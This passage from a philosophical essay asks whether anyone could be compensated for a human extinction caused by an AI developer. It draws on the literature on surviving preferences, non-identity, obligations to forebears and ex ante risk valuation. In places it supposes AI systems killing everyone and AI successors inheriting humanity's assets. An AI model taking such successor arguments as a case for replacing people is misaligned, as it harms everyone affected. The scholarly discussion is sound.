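A trust with an AI executor could do more, since it could follow instructions that call for judgement. Suppose it recovers the novelist's stolen manuscript and prints ten thousand copies. This removes the obstacle the thief created, but there are no readers. If AI systems could appreciate a novel, some novelists might accept them as readers and others would not. An astronomer who wanted a sky survey finished, whether or not anyone would look at it, is easier to satisfy, because the executor can keep the telescope running and complete the survey.

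Finishing the survey fulfils the astronomer's surviving preference, and on either of Stemplowska's views it could mitigate the wrong of killing her, since the catastrophe stopped her from finishing it herself. The executor need not care about her for this to count. But Stemplowska thinks that affirming a victim's worth requires acting at least partly because the wish was the victim's, so an executor with no motives could finish the survey without affirming the astronomer's worth. The survey is reparation only if the developer pays for it. If the astronomer left the money herself, the executor is only carrying out her will, as it would have done if she had died of old age.

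It is harder to say whether the executor has a surviving duty. An ordinary program isn't bound by promises. But if an AI system could understand a promise and choose to keep it, it might be in Barbara's position, and someone with a duty to humanity would have survived humanity. It would still lack one of Barbara's reasons for keeping a promise, because no people would be left whose trust in promises needed protecting.

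A wish for a forest to recover can come true without readers or heirs. Suppose a conservationist spent her working life restoring a forest and wanted it to grow back whether or not anyone was there to see it. If it grew back unaided after extinction, as it might, then on Pitcher's account her life would have gone better, since the forest was her own project, unlike Parfit's passing hope for the stranger. But the catastrophe that killed her also removed the loggers, and a murderer does not compensate his victim if the murder happens to bring about something she wanted. For Stemplowska, mitigation has to respond to the injustice with the victim in mind. Machines that replanted the forest on the developer's orders, in response to the conservationist's death, would come closer to compensating her, because they would be acting much like the person who gave to the forest fund in the murdered activist's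 place.

She may not have wanted it. Many people who plant trees are thinking of grandchildren, or at least of someone who will walk there. Stemplowska accepts that our guesses about the wishes of the dead get worse as circumstances change, and it is hard to think of a greater change than the disappearance of everyone else. A developer could avoid some of the guesswork by asking people beforehand what they would still want if nobody survived, though many might say they wanted nothing.

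Even where the wish is clear, the forest's return would not compensate the conservationist for losing her life. If she died at forty, she lost perhaps another forty years and everything besides conservation that she would have done in them. To compensate her, the forest's return would have to matter more to her than all of that, and few people care about anything that much. A two-year-old has no wishes about what should happen after death, so a machine would have none to carry out.

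## Could other generations, or anyone else, be the recipients?

A payment that comes too late for the people who die might still go to people not yet born, people who died long before the catastrophe, humanity as a group, or the animals and machines that outlast humanity. To be compensated in their own right, any of these would need to have lost something through the extinction and be there to receive the payment. A recipient who lost nothing might still accept payment as a trustee for those who lost something.

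### Descendants who will live with a harm

Governments already set money aside for people who do not exist yet. In 2017 Germany created KENFO, a €24.1 billion fund to pay for managing nuclear waste. According to *Delays and Deferrals in Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2024), the goal is for the fund to earn enough on its investments that future taxpayers never have to contribute. The fund may fall short, because Germany is behind schedule in choosing a site for the waste and has underestimated the cost of disposal before.

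KENFO mostly prevents a loss, by paying a bill so that someone born in 2060 will not have to. A similar fund could also compensate people. If a canister leaked in 2150 and people in a nearby village fell ill, they could claim on the fund and spend the money on treatment or on houses elsewhere.

*The Ethical Aspects of Choosing a Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2024) questions what compensation one generation could offer the next for depleted resources and a damaged environment, and how the later generation could collect it. A fund would make collection possible if some institution lasted long enough to run it. Deciding what to put in the fund is harder, since nobody knows what people in 2150 will need. The philosopher Behnam Taebi, whose work the paper discusses, thinks that our obligations are to limit the use of uranium and to store the waste safely, which are both ways of making compensation unnecessary.

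If everyone dies in 2040, there will be no villagers to claim on the fund when the canister leaks.

### People who would not exist without the harm

Compensating future people is puzzling even when they will certainly exist. In a chapter of the collection that Chapman edited, the political scientist James Fishkin imagines a woman taking a medicine that would cause serious disabilities in any child she conceived now. If she waits, she will probably have a healthy child. Many people think she should wait for the child's sake, but then the child she would have conceived now will never exist. She will have a different child, as different from the first as any two siblings are from each other.

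The non-identity problem affects whole populations as well as individuals. *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) describes a policy that would cause radioactive pollution and make a group of future people ill. The policy would also change the world so much that, without it, these people would never be born and others would live instead. If their lives are worth living, none of them can complain that the policy made them worse off.

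Fishkin finds the same problem in payments for past injustice. Alex Haley, the author of *Roots*, traced his family back to people whom slavers had kidnapped in West Africa. Full compensation would put Haley in the position he would have been in without the kidnapping, but then his ancestors would have had other descendants and Haley would not have been born.

Nozick's condition for full compensation, u(A, C) ≥ u(not A, 0), shows how these cases differ from extinction. It applies only if the same person exists on both sides of the inequality.

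| Person | If the act happens | If it does not | The comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A villager already living there when the canister leaks | Exists, and is ill | Exists, and is healthy | Works normally |
| A member of P, or Alex Haley | Exists | Never exists | Has no right-hand side |
| Someone whom extinction kills | Dies early | Lives on | Has both sides, but a later payment adds little or nothing to the left |
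| Someone who would have been born afterwards | Never exists | Exists | Has no left-hand side |

In non-identity cases, the recipient exists, but it is hard to say what they have lost. Haley, for example, could have received a payment. A government could also compensate the members of P for their illness without solving the non-identity problem, perhaps because it thinks everyone has a right to clean water, regardless of what caused them to exist. Nobody can compensate people whom extinction prevents from being born.

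One way around the non-identity problem is to compare outcomes without asking who is in them. The healthy population is better off than P would be, so the polluting policy is worse, even though it is worse for nobody. Utilitarians reason like this, and they can add that extinction is worse still because it removes all the happiness of later generations. Fishkin points out that this view leaves no place for compensation, because money should go wherever it does the most good and the victims of an injustice have no special claim to it. So a utilitarian can regard the loss of future generations as enormous without thinking that anyone is owed anything for it.

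### Do people who are never born have a complaint?

People who count lost future lives as a cost of extinction face a question that *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* raises in passing: "a cost to whom?"

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks that not creating a person burdens no one. Her argument starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle only for personal reasons, about what it would do to them. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) report in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Finneron-Burns holds that we can "only wrong someone who did, does or will actually exist". If we follow a principle that allows us not to create a person, then, nobody exists who has been burdened by it. She adds that existence is not one of a person's interests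 either, because people must exist before they can have interests.

Finneron-Burns's view is an instance of what Parfit called the No Complainants Claim, that an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone whom it has wronged. She still thinks that killing everyone would be wrong because of its effects on people who already exist, such as their premature deaths.

Johann Frick, another contractualist, also denies that the happy lives extinction prevents are what make it bad. He defends the intuition that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse, and supports it with an example from Broome. When governments value road safety, they count the people whose lives it saves but ignore the descendants those people will have. Courts do much the same when they award damages for a death, since nobody claims on behalf of grandchildren the victim never had. Beard and Kaczmarek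 suggest instead that governments ignore these descendants because we know too little about them to say what their lives would be worth. Where we do know something, as with genetic screening, they say we count it.

Beard and Kaczmarek consider several ways for a possible person to have a claim. One is that never existing is as bad as having a life of no value, so a person who might have been happy is worse off for not being born. This would give a complaint to every person whom anyone fails to create, and hardly any principle would survive so many objections. They prefer an idea from Parfit's last paper, that a happy life can be good for the person who lives it without being better for that person than never existing. Preventing the life then denies someone a benefit. Beard and Kaczmarek think this is enough for a claim, though existing people's claims may take priority.

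They also point out that, to almost everyone, it seems wrong to create a child who will have nothing but misery, because of what that does to the child. Yet the child would not have been better off in any ordinary sense if it had never existed. If we can harm someone by creating them, it would be odd if we could not benefit someone in the same way.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, thinks that the two cases can be treated differently. She discusses Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone now alive happier but also infertile. In her version, the pill raises each living person's well-being from 8 to 10, but if everyone takes it, a great many later people who would have had 10 each never exist. Roberts agrees with McMahan that these possible people matter for their own sakes and that existing would benefit them, but she defends the view that a loss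 counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. On this view, the miserable child's loss counts because the child exists to suffer it, while the happy child's loss doesn't count because the child never exists in the outcome where the loss occurs.

McMahan believes that the losses of people who never exist help to make extinction terrible. Roberts argues only that he has not ruled out her alternative. Whoever is right about which outcomes are worse, compensation has to meet a condition close to hers, because a person must exist in the outcome in which the payment is made.

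Suppose Beard and Kaczmarek are right that a woman who would have been born in 2090 has a claim against whoever causes extinction in 2040. They locate her in the outcome where humanity survives and she is alive and glad of it. Nobody owes her compensation in that outcome, because there has been no extinction, and in the outcome where she may be owed something, she does not exist. We also cannot say which possible people to compensate, since countless others might have been born in place of each person who would have been born in 2090. Only existing would satisfy her claim. A developer could bring that about, or at least leave it possible, by not causing the catastrophe, but that would respect her claim rather than compensate her for a breach of it.

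### Could we repay our forebears?

Past people at least have definite identities, and some of them sacrificed a great deal for those who came later. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard argued that extinction would wrong these people by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. They were replying to the No Complainants Claim. Even if everyone now alive agreed to end humanity, they said, the people who made those sacrifices would have a complaint.

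Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a man called Jeff, who needs a new liver through no fault of his own. A stranger, Michael, donates part of his own liver, which shortens his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael. More generally, Kaczmarek and Beard hold that when people go beyond their duty and make a great sacrifice so that others can achieve a greater good, the others wrong them by failing to promote that good.

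In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns replied that it is unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice would involve, and that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence. She also argued that we do not betray our forebears' trust, because trust requires an agreement and we never made one with them. If she gave her neighbours a million dollars hoping they would start a college fund for their children, and they spent it on a new kitchen, they would not have betrayed her trust.

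Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray a kind of trust, but may be justified in doing so. The donor trusted them to respond to the moral reasons her gift created, whether or not they had agreed to anything. But those reasons don't require anyone to accept a greater sacrifice than the original one, and putting the children first might be too much to ask of people who badly want a different life.

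They also treat the worth of a sacrifice as a matter of degree, so there is no need to say exactly how long humanity must last for our forebears' efforts to have been worthwhile. They assume that a good life is good for the person who has it, but not that this gives anyone a moral reason to create people. In their view, the reasons come from those who made the sacrifices. They add that we are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who helped to avert nuclear war, although many of us would never have been born if the war had happened and so are not better off because of the officers' decisions.

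The rejoinder is persuasive about trust, but it makes the duty fairly weak. A reason that a new kitchen can outweigh will not settle much by itself, although a company that could avoid a catastrophe by waiting two years would have a poorer excuse than the neighbours. It is also uncertain how many people made sacrifices for the distant future. A mother who went hungry in 1840 so that her children could eat was probably thinking of those children, and her sacrifice did feed them.

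If our forebears do have a complaint, it is hard to think of anything except continued human life that could remedy it. Jeff's estate might make amends to Michael by paying for somebody else's transplant, so that another patient would get the years that Jeff threw away. This would restore some of the point of Michael's sacrifice, as means-replacing compensation does, but it requires other patients, and after extinction there are none.

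A monument to the people who wiped out smallpox would offer them honour in place of the future they were helping to secure. That would be ends-displacing compensation at best. On Kaczmarek and Beard's account, it would also fall short of what benefactors expect, which is that we heed the reasons for their sacrifice and not just please them.

Past sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile, so a developer might try to make them more worthwhile before the catastrophe. If its systems cured malaria ten years early, the work of everyone who had fought the disease would have achieved more. This would count for something, because extinction does not erase the good that past sacrifices have already done. For example, it would not change the fact that smallpox killed no one in 1990. But the cure would benefit only people already alive, and a few good years for them would have to outweigh everything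 that later generations might have done with the same inheritance.

Payment may be the wrong remedy for another reason. Kaczmarek and Beard think that squandering past people's sacrifices wrongs them without being in any way worse for them. If so, our forebears have suffered no loss for a payment to make up, and a payment would not repair the wrong that remains.

### Humanity as a group

Groups can outlast their members, so they seem like promising recipients. Fishkin thinks paying a group may avoid the problem that Alex Haley would not have existed without slavery. He suggests that without slavery and discrimination, Americans might not have thought much about race, and African Americans might not have formed a distinct group. We can still ask how people in such a society would have fared and use that as the standard for paying the group's present members, even if they are not the same individuals.

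Fishkin sets two conditions on such payments. The money must go mainly to the members whom the injustice hurt most, and the payer must be answerable for the injustice, as a government or a long-lived company can be for what it did generations ago. He writes that it would have seemed a "travesty" if Germany had paid compensation for the Holocaust mostly to Jews in America and elsewhere who had escaped it. The successor organisations in Germany could collect property for a whole people, but by Fishkin's test they compensated that people only to the extent that the money went to those who had suffered.

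Humanity cannot meet the first condition after extinction, since every member has suffered the worst harm and none is left. Fishkin's standard of comparison would not help either, because he thinks the group might not have existed if the injustice had never happened, whereas in extinction the group's disappearance is part of the injury.

Frick thinks that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, because of capacities such as language, moral reasoning, art and a sense of history. He concludes that we have reason to make sure that it survives and flourishes, whether or not it has members who can be compensated. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, similarly argues that extinction would be regrettable because humanity still has important work to do, and thinks that further cultural developments could make our history more meaningful as a whole. Masny (2025),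 in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replies that if a meaningful history is like a meaningful life, our reasons to survive differ substantially from the ones Knutzen describes.

Either view might explain why extinction would be a great loss, but neither identifies anyone who would be owed compensation. When a fire destroys a unique painting, the insurer pays the owner, and nobody thinks the payment benefits the painting. If we should regret the end of humanity itself, then humanity is like the painting, and no one is left in the position of the owner.

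Whether the group has disappeared also depends on what "humanity" means. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns discusses a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can keep themselves alive but cannot rebuild the population. The species still exists, yet she thinks humanity is over. In another case, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and human bodies live on without science or art. She concludes that humanity consists of human beings with reason, culture and flourishing lives, and that it ends if any of these is lost.

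On this definition, humanity can end while there are still people to compensate. Food and medicine would help the last couple as much as anyone else. The virus's victims would resemble the brain-injured accident victims in Goodin's chapter, though they too would benefit from care.

A developer might try to compensate humanity by bringing it back, for example by storing frozen embryos in a bunker with machines that could raise the children a hundred years after everyone else had died. Strictly speaking, this would no longer be extinction, because there would be descendants. It would preserve the species, and some of what Frick values might return. But Frick imagines a world in which each generation dies before the next is born and leaves no trace, and he thinks that much of what we mean by humanity would be missing from it. To preserve more of this, the developer would also have to leave the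 children an extensive library.

The children would be real people who could receive money, education and apologies. But they would owe their existence to the catastrophe, since no one would have started the machines otherwise. If their lives were good, they, like the members of P, would have suffered no identifiable loss. Paying them would also not compensate the people who died, except perhaps those who had wanted humanity to continue in this way.

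### Animals and machines

Animals would probably survive many of the catastrophes that could kill all humans, and AI systems might survive some of them. A developer could leave land to animals and money to AI systems. Legal ownership would mean little without courts, but elephants could still use a forest, and an AI system could run a power station if it controlled the switches.

Paying one person can compensate another. Suppose a driver breaks a man's leg, and the man asks for his damages to go to his sister. Paying her compensates him, because he has chosen to use the money to help her. If the driver pays her without asking him, and he needed the money for rent, his loss is as great as before. If she was also in the car and broke her arm, the driver owes her something too, but that payment is for her arm. If she was unhurt and her brother never wanted her to have the money, the payment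 is a gift.

So a transfer to a third party compensates the victim only if it gives the victim control over where the money goes or achieves something the victim cared about. The second option relies on preferences that outlast a person, and so has the same limits as any appeal to them.

Pet dogs would lose a great deal if their owners died. Machines that opened doors and put out food would compensate the dogs for part of that loss and do what many owners would have wanted. Wild elephants would lose much less, and they might well gain from the absence of hunters and farmers. Leaving them a forest would be a gift rather than compensation, except for what it did for people who had cared about elephants. A developer might have good reasons to make that gift, but it could not count the forest toward what it owed a bus driver in Lima who had never thought about elephants.

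AI successors are harder to classify, because some philosophers would count them as part of humanity. Finneron-Burns notes that Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and that Toby Ord would include any new moral agents we gave rise to. In this sense, humanity would not have ended if conscious machines made discoveries and enjoyed themselves for millions of years. Derek Shiller argues that we should engineer our own extinction if artificial beings would live much better lives with our resources. Finneron-Burns resists this because she thinks it can matter to us that human beings are the ones who flourish, even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the universe.

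Even on Bostrom's definition, the successors' gains would not compensate the people who had died to make room for them. Fishkin illustrates the problem by asking his readers to imagine that he could painlessly replace them all with people who would enjoy his chapter more. The replacements might gain more than the original readers lost, but the original readers would receive none of it. If the AI systems had caused the catastrophe, giving them the assets would be like letting a murderer inherit from his victim.

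Uploads might be an exception. An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, ideally with its memories, values and consciousness intact. If a woman's upload is the same person as the woman, paying the upload compensates her. She has lost her body and perhaps everyone she knew, but she has survived and can say whether the compensation is enough. If the upload is only a very good copy, she is dead and the money has gone to someone else.

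### Wronged but beyond payment

Extinction could still wrong people, because whether they were wronged depends on what happened to them while they were alive, not on who is left to be paid. Finneron-Burns accepts that killing everyone would be wrong, even though she thinks the unborn have no complaint.

Glover's pill leads to a slower kind of extinction, in which nobody dies early. If everyone takes it willingly, many people who could receive compensation will still be alive for several decades. The No Complainants Claim implies that they are owed none, because each of them has agreed to the pill and is happier for it, and the people who will never be born cannot object. Kaczmarek and Beard would reply that the pill still wrongs our forebears, who cannot receive compensation. If one woman refused the pill and her neighbours put it in her tea, they would wrong her on any of these views, and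 she could be compensated during the rest of her life.

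## Can people be compensated in advance for a risk of extinction?

A developer could pay people for a risk of extinction in advance, while they can still spend the money. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether paying people in advance for a risk of death compensates anyone. They were thinking of tunnels, roads and power stations, which kill a few people, and part of their argument changes when either everyone dies or no one does.

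### The compensation test and Mishan's device

Suppose a government wants to build a road. Under the compensation test, it asks everyone who would lose from the road what is the least they would accept as full compensation, and everyone who would gain what is the most they would pay to have it. If the gainers would pay more than the losers would accept, the gainers can compensate the losers and still be better off, so the road is an improvement. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed the test in 1939, thought the gainers only had to be able to pay. In his 1978 paper, Broome assumes that they actually do pay, because he thinks the test is invalid otherwise.

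The test is still in use. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for relying on Kaldor and Hicks's version in 2023, when it valued lives lost to climate change.

The test is hard to apply to projects that kill people. If no finite sum compensates someone for an immediate death, a single death makes the losses infinite. The government would then have to reject a project that would spare millions of people great suffering if building it would kill one worker. In 1969 the economist E. J. Mishan found a way to avoid this result. Governments seldom know who a project will kill, and a project usually just raises many people's risk of dying slightly. People accept finite sums for small risks, so Mishan added up those sums and counted the total as the cost of the deaths.

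*Life and Death Choices*, a chapter in a textbook of welfare economics, shows that a project's value can depend on whether compensation is set for a risk of death or for certain death. A project brings benefits worth $50 million, costs $20 million and kills five workers. If the sums that workers accept for the risk come to $1 million per expected death, the project has a net benefit of $25 million. Afterwards, it is known which five workers died. Suppose each of them would have wanted $11 million for his family if he had been asked beforehand to accept certain death. At that price, the same project loses $25 million.

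### Broome's objection

Broome thinks Mishan's method tricks people. He imagines a government that wants to close the only centre treating a rare disease. The disease is fatal without treatment, only a government laboratory can diagnose it, and some test results are pending. Today everyone has a small chance of having the disease and would accept a modest sum for the extra risk. Tomorrow the results will arrive, and the people who have it will refuse any sum. By Mishan's method, the government should approve the closure if it decides today and reject it if it waits a day.

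In another version, a computer has already listed the people who will die, and the list is in a sealed box. The project would have failed the test if anyone had opened the box, but the government goes ahead because it is still shut. Alternatively, officials have read the names and kept them secret so that they can still compensate the victims cheaply.

The method can also favor more deaths over fewer. Broome compares a project that will kill one person, whose name the planners know, with a project that will kill a thousand people whom nobody can yet identify. The one person would refuse every offer, whereas everyone exposed to the other project would accept a finite sum, so planners using the method would choose the project that kills a thousand. And if people ignore any risk below one in ten million, a country of fifty million could kill five of its citizens at random and count the cost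 as zero.

Mishan had defended his figures on the principle that people know their own interests best. Broome replies that the people who are going to die have an interest in refusing every offer but do not know it, because they know only their probability of dying. The government does not know who they are either, but it knows that some people will die and that no sum would be enough for them. It therefore knows more about the cost than the people it is asking. Broome concludes that the correct valuation is the ex post one, made once the project's effects are settled. An earlier valuation, based on people's choices about risks, measures only the expectations that the project creates.

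He does not conclude that every project that kills is wrong. A project can harm one person and still be worth doing. The compensation test cannot settle such cases, because it only identifies projects that could leave nobody worse off.

In his later *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) holds that a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is one ten-thousandth as bad as death itself. The payment a person demands for accepting a risk rises faster than the risk, because she becomes less likely to live to spend the money, and at some point perhaps no sum is enough. A risk of death can therefore have a definite, finite badness that this payment does not measure. Broome adds that his way of valuing lives leaves out any value the human species has apart from its members, and so may miss some of the badness of extinction.

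### The replies

In 1979, the *Journal of Public Economics* printed three replies to Broome. The shortest, Alan Williams's *A note on ‘trying to value a life’*, was two pages long. The other two, by Michael Jones-Lee and by James Buchanan and Roger Faith, raised objections that economists took up later.

Jones-Lee objected that Broome's paradox arises only if people are purely selfish or cannot leave anything to their families. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, quotes him and agrees that someone who can provide for dependants has a use for money even when about to die. She doubts that this changes much, because many parents think their children need them more than the money. She takes a position between Broome's and Jones-Lee's, holding that it is legitimate to price small risks by asking people what they would accept, but not large ones, because money is worth less to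 people the less likely they are to live to spend it.

Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, works out how a person's price for certain death depends on heirs. Let x be the amount a man has to spend on himself, K a number for how much he fears death, and A the weight he gives to money in his heirs' hands compared with money in his own. If well-being rises with the square root of spending, and he has already bought as much life insurance as he wants, the addition to his estate that would make him indifferent between living and dying is:

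X = (√x + K)² / A² − A²x

Feldman sets x at $25,000, K at 16,286 and A at 2, and calculates a sum of $67.5 million. If the man cares half as much about his heirs, so that A is 1, the formula gives about $270 million. The sum grows without limit as A approaches zero.

In an extinction, A is zero for practically everyone, even loving parents, because their children die too and cannot spend a bequest. The exceptions are people like the astronomer whose sky survey a machine could finish. So Jones-Lee's reply works for many deaths in tunnels but not for extinction. To keep his argument simple, Broome assumed there were no bequests, and in an extinction that assumption is true.

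Buchanan and Faith defended Mishan's method on different grounds. They held that the only test of whether one project is better for everyone than another is whether everyone affected agrees. Usher (1985), in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, quotes their reply and sides with them against Broome. Telling people about the sealed box need not change their minds, because a worker who knows that it holds five names out of a hundred thousand still has the same small chance of being on the list and may still want the money. But the reply is much weaker if officials have read the names, since the people on the list would not agree if they knew what the officials know.

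*Life and Death Choices* mentions the response that the later valuation is irrelevant because society often has to decide before anyone knows who will die. The chapter also shows that the inconsistency between the earlier and later valuations disappears if planners add up well-being instead of money. In its example, a project gives a hundred people $15,000 each and raises the expected number of deaths among them from one to two. Each person would have accepted the extra risk for $10,000, so the project passes the money test beforehand. It fails afterwards because the extra victim's price is $11 million and the whole group gained only $1.5 million. Total well-being is the same in both valuations because the sum of each person's expected well-being equals the average total across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

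This is a consistent way to choose between projects, but it doesn't compensate anyone. The extra victim is still worse off, and the planners have decided that other people's gains outweigh the victim's loss.

### When everyone dies or no one does

Broome and his critics were discussing scattered deaths. If each of eight billion people independently runs a one in a thousand risk of death, about eight million of them will die, and someone is virtually certain to end up uncompensated. A one in a thousand risk of extinction has the same expected number of deaths, but there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody dies and everybody keeps the money.

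The sealed box example can be adapted to this case. Suppose a developer is about to switch on a powerful AI system. Whether the system will kill everyone depends on features it already has but nobody understands. A computer has worked out the answer and put it in a sealed box, which contains either the name of every living person or a blank sheet. On all the other evidence, the chance that the box contains the names is one in a thousand. Everyone has accepted a payment for that risk.

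Broome's government knew without looking that its box contained names and that the people named would refuse every offer, but the developer doesn't know whether there are any names in its box. If people opened the developer's box, they would most likely find a blank sheet and have no risk to be paid for, so their ignorance usually costs the developer money. Their ignorance also doesn't benefit one group at the expense of another. In the case of the rare disease, healthy people pay less tax because sick people don't yet know they are sick. Here, either everyone will die, including the developer's own staff, or nobody will.

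That part of Broome's complaint therefore no longer applies, but he also thought it wrong to exploit ignorance that someone could remove, whether by opening a box or by doing more research. A developer that could find out what its system will do, but pays people instead, is treating them much as the government did. If the developer has already found the names, or tells the public the risk is one in a thousand when it has private evidence that the risk is one in ten, it is in the same position as the officials who kept quiet.

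His most direct argument also applies in a weaker form. He held that nobody can justify a project by claiming that it harms no one when, after all the payments, somebody is dead. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000, a developer avoids this objection 999 times out of 1,000, but otherwise the objection applies to every person on Earth. Beforehand, the developer could truthfully tell people at most that it has paid them for the risk and that they will probably not end up worse off.

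More of the original complaint returns when the risks are repeated. Suppose there are a hundred projects, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of causing extinction, and people accept a payment for each one as it comes. The chance that all hundred turn out to be harmless is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so extinction is more likely than not. Nobody can tell in advance which project would cause it, just as nobody can tell Broome's victims from their neighbours. People who judged each payment on its own might never have accepted the whole series.

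His comparison of one victim with a thousand also applies to extinction. Suppose one project is certain to kill a man whose name everyone knows, and another has a one in a thousand chance of killing everybody. Mishan's method ranks the second project higher, despite its eight million expected deaths, because the man would refuse any sum and the rest of us might accept one. If people ignored risks of one in ten million, the method would assign no cost to an extinction risk of that size, which amounts to 800 expected deaths. These results are good reasons not to rank projects by the payments that people accept, but they do not show that anyone who accepted a payment was cheated.

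A real catastrophe might also leave survivors, since a system that could kill everyone could presumably kill only some people. Broome's objection would apply in full to those deaths.

### Does it matter that the deaths come together?

Broome preferred to judge a project by how it turns out. The economist Marc Fleurbaey does so too, yet he arrives at a criterion that often respects people's own choices about risk. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, takes each possible outcome and finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. He then averages these levels, weighting each by its probability. If people's levels of well-being in one outcome are u₁ to uₙ, the equivalent level might be:

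e = φ⁻¹((φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)) / n)

The function φ rises more slowly at higher levels of well-being, so an unequal outcome gets a lower score than an equal one with the same average. When everyone has the same well-being, e equals that level. So if people would be as well off as one another in every outcome of a risk, the criterion gives the same result as each person's expected well-being. If they would all take the risk, concern about inequality gives an observer no reason to stop them.

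Fleurbaey compares three hazards, each of which gives two people an even chance of dying. His ranking is easy to reproduce for a population of just those two, with life counting as 1, death as 0, and the square root as φ:

| Hazard | Expected deaths | Chance that someone dies | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of them dies | 1 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Each runs an independent risk | 1 | 75% | 0.375 |
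| Both die or neither does | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

Many people would find it strange that the hazard most likely to kill everybody gets the best score. Fleurbaey thinks this reaction comes from worrying about later generations, who might never exist if there is a catastrophe. He sets the worry aside by assuming a fixed population that already includes everyone relevant. Extinction does not fit that assumption, because it determines whether later generations exist, so his result applies at most to the people now alive.

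It may not fully cover even them. In Fleurbaey's example, outcomes are measured by how well people's whole lives go, and extinction would leave those lives very unequal. A woman of ninety would have lived nearly all of her life, and a baby only a few months. A criterion that penalises unequal outcomes should count this against the risk, even though both die on the same day.

Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, thinks that the ranking of risky options depends on what a policymaker is worried about. He imagines three people who like an unregulated food, such as raw milk, that may be contaminated. In one version, the food has a one in three chance of killing all of them. In another, it is certain to kill exactly one, and each has a one in three chance of being the victim. Regulation would make the food safe but reduce everyone's benefit by a third. A policymaker who cares only about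 unequal outcomes will think the shared risk in the first version no worse than regulation, while one who cares only about avoiding catastrophes will think it the worst option. Bovens suggests that catastrophe may matter more when the worst outcome is death, and inequality when it is a ruinous medical bill.

Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that sharing risk equally can conflict with avoiding catastrophe. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, there will be exactly one death. If each instead has an independent one in two chance of dying, there is a one in four chance that both will die. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extend Keeney's result to risks that are not independent. They prove that, for two people, a closer correlation between the risks makes the pattern of deaths more catastrophic, even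 if neither person's own risk changes. Sharing a risk more equally makes the pattern less catastrophic only if it also makes the two sufficiently less likely to die together.

An all-or-nothing risk of extinction gives everyone the same chance of dying, so nobody can complain of bearing more than their share. But for a given number of expected deaths, no other pattern of risk is as catastrophic.

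Mishan himself came to see that the size of each person's risk is not all that matters to people. In a note to *Consistency in the Valuation of Life* (Mishan 1985), he points out that a yearly risk of one in a thousand could mean scattered deaths across a region, or the destruction each year of one community of 10,000 people out of a thousand such communities. He thinks people will not generally be indifferent between the two. A miner who accepts a bonus for dangerous work expects that if he dies, his wife and children will still be alive and his town will still be there. His bonus is therefore poor evidence of what he would accept for a risk of extinction.

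### Money now, or money if we survive

People can benefit from money they receive years before a catastrophe. A woman who receives a payment in 2027 could work fewer hours, visit her sister in Australia and mend the roof. If everyone dies in 2035, she will still have had eight better years. She would not have this benefit from a survival-conditional payment, which people receive only if the catastrophe does not happen. For example, if a company had promised her a share of its profits from 2040, she would get nothing.

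Either kind of payment could still compensate a person fairly in advance. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe on a certain date, and F the well-being she would have after that date without the catastrophe. The risk lowers her expected well-being by pF, so an upfront payment has to add at least pF to her life before the date. A survival-conditional payment reaches her only with probability 1 − p, so it has to add at least pF/(1 − p) after the date. At a risk of 1 per cent, these amounts are nearly the same. At 50 per cent, the upfront payment must add at least F/2, and the survival-conditional payment must add at least F, doubling the well-being she would otherwise have after the date.

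Upfront and survival-conditional payments both have practical limits. People can enjoy only so much in a short time, so an upfront payment that arrives a week before the catastrophe will hardly compensate them for a serious risk. A survival-conditional payment can also come too late to help the recipient. A man of eighty, for example, has little to gain from a dividend that starts in 2040.

A payment made only if humanity survives reaches people only when they have lost nothing. Similarly, if an army paid danger money only to soldiers who came home, soldiers might enlist on those terms, but those who were killed would get nothing.

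A bet from January 2017 shows why the timing of payment matters. The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that AI would end the world soon, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, thought that it might. Yudkowsky could not have collected any winnings after extinction, so Caplan paid him $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended as long as there are biological humans on the Earth's surface.

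If Caplan wins, he will have earned about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. Yudkowsky has in effect taken out a loan that he does not have to repay if everyone dies. If he valued money equally at both dates, the bet would be worth taking only if he thought catastrophe more likely than not. The $100 was not compensation, because Caplan was not exposing Yudkowsky to any danger. If a developer copied the arrangement, it would compensate people badly, since every survivor would have to repay twice what they had received.

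AI developers have mostly promised to share their gains later rather than in advance. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if these ever passed a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of the world's annual output. People would receive some of the money in time if a company made such profits for several years before one of its later systems caused a catastrophe, but they might receive none if the system that earned the profits also killed everyone.

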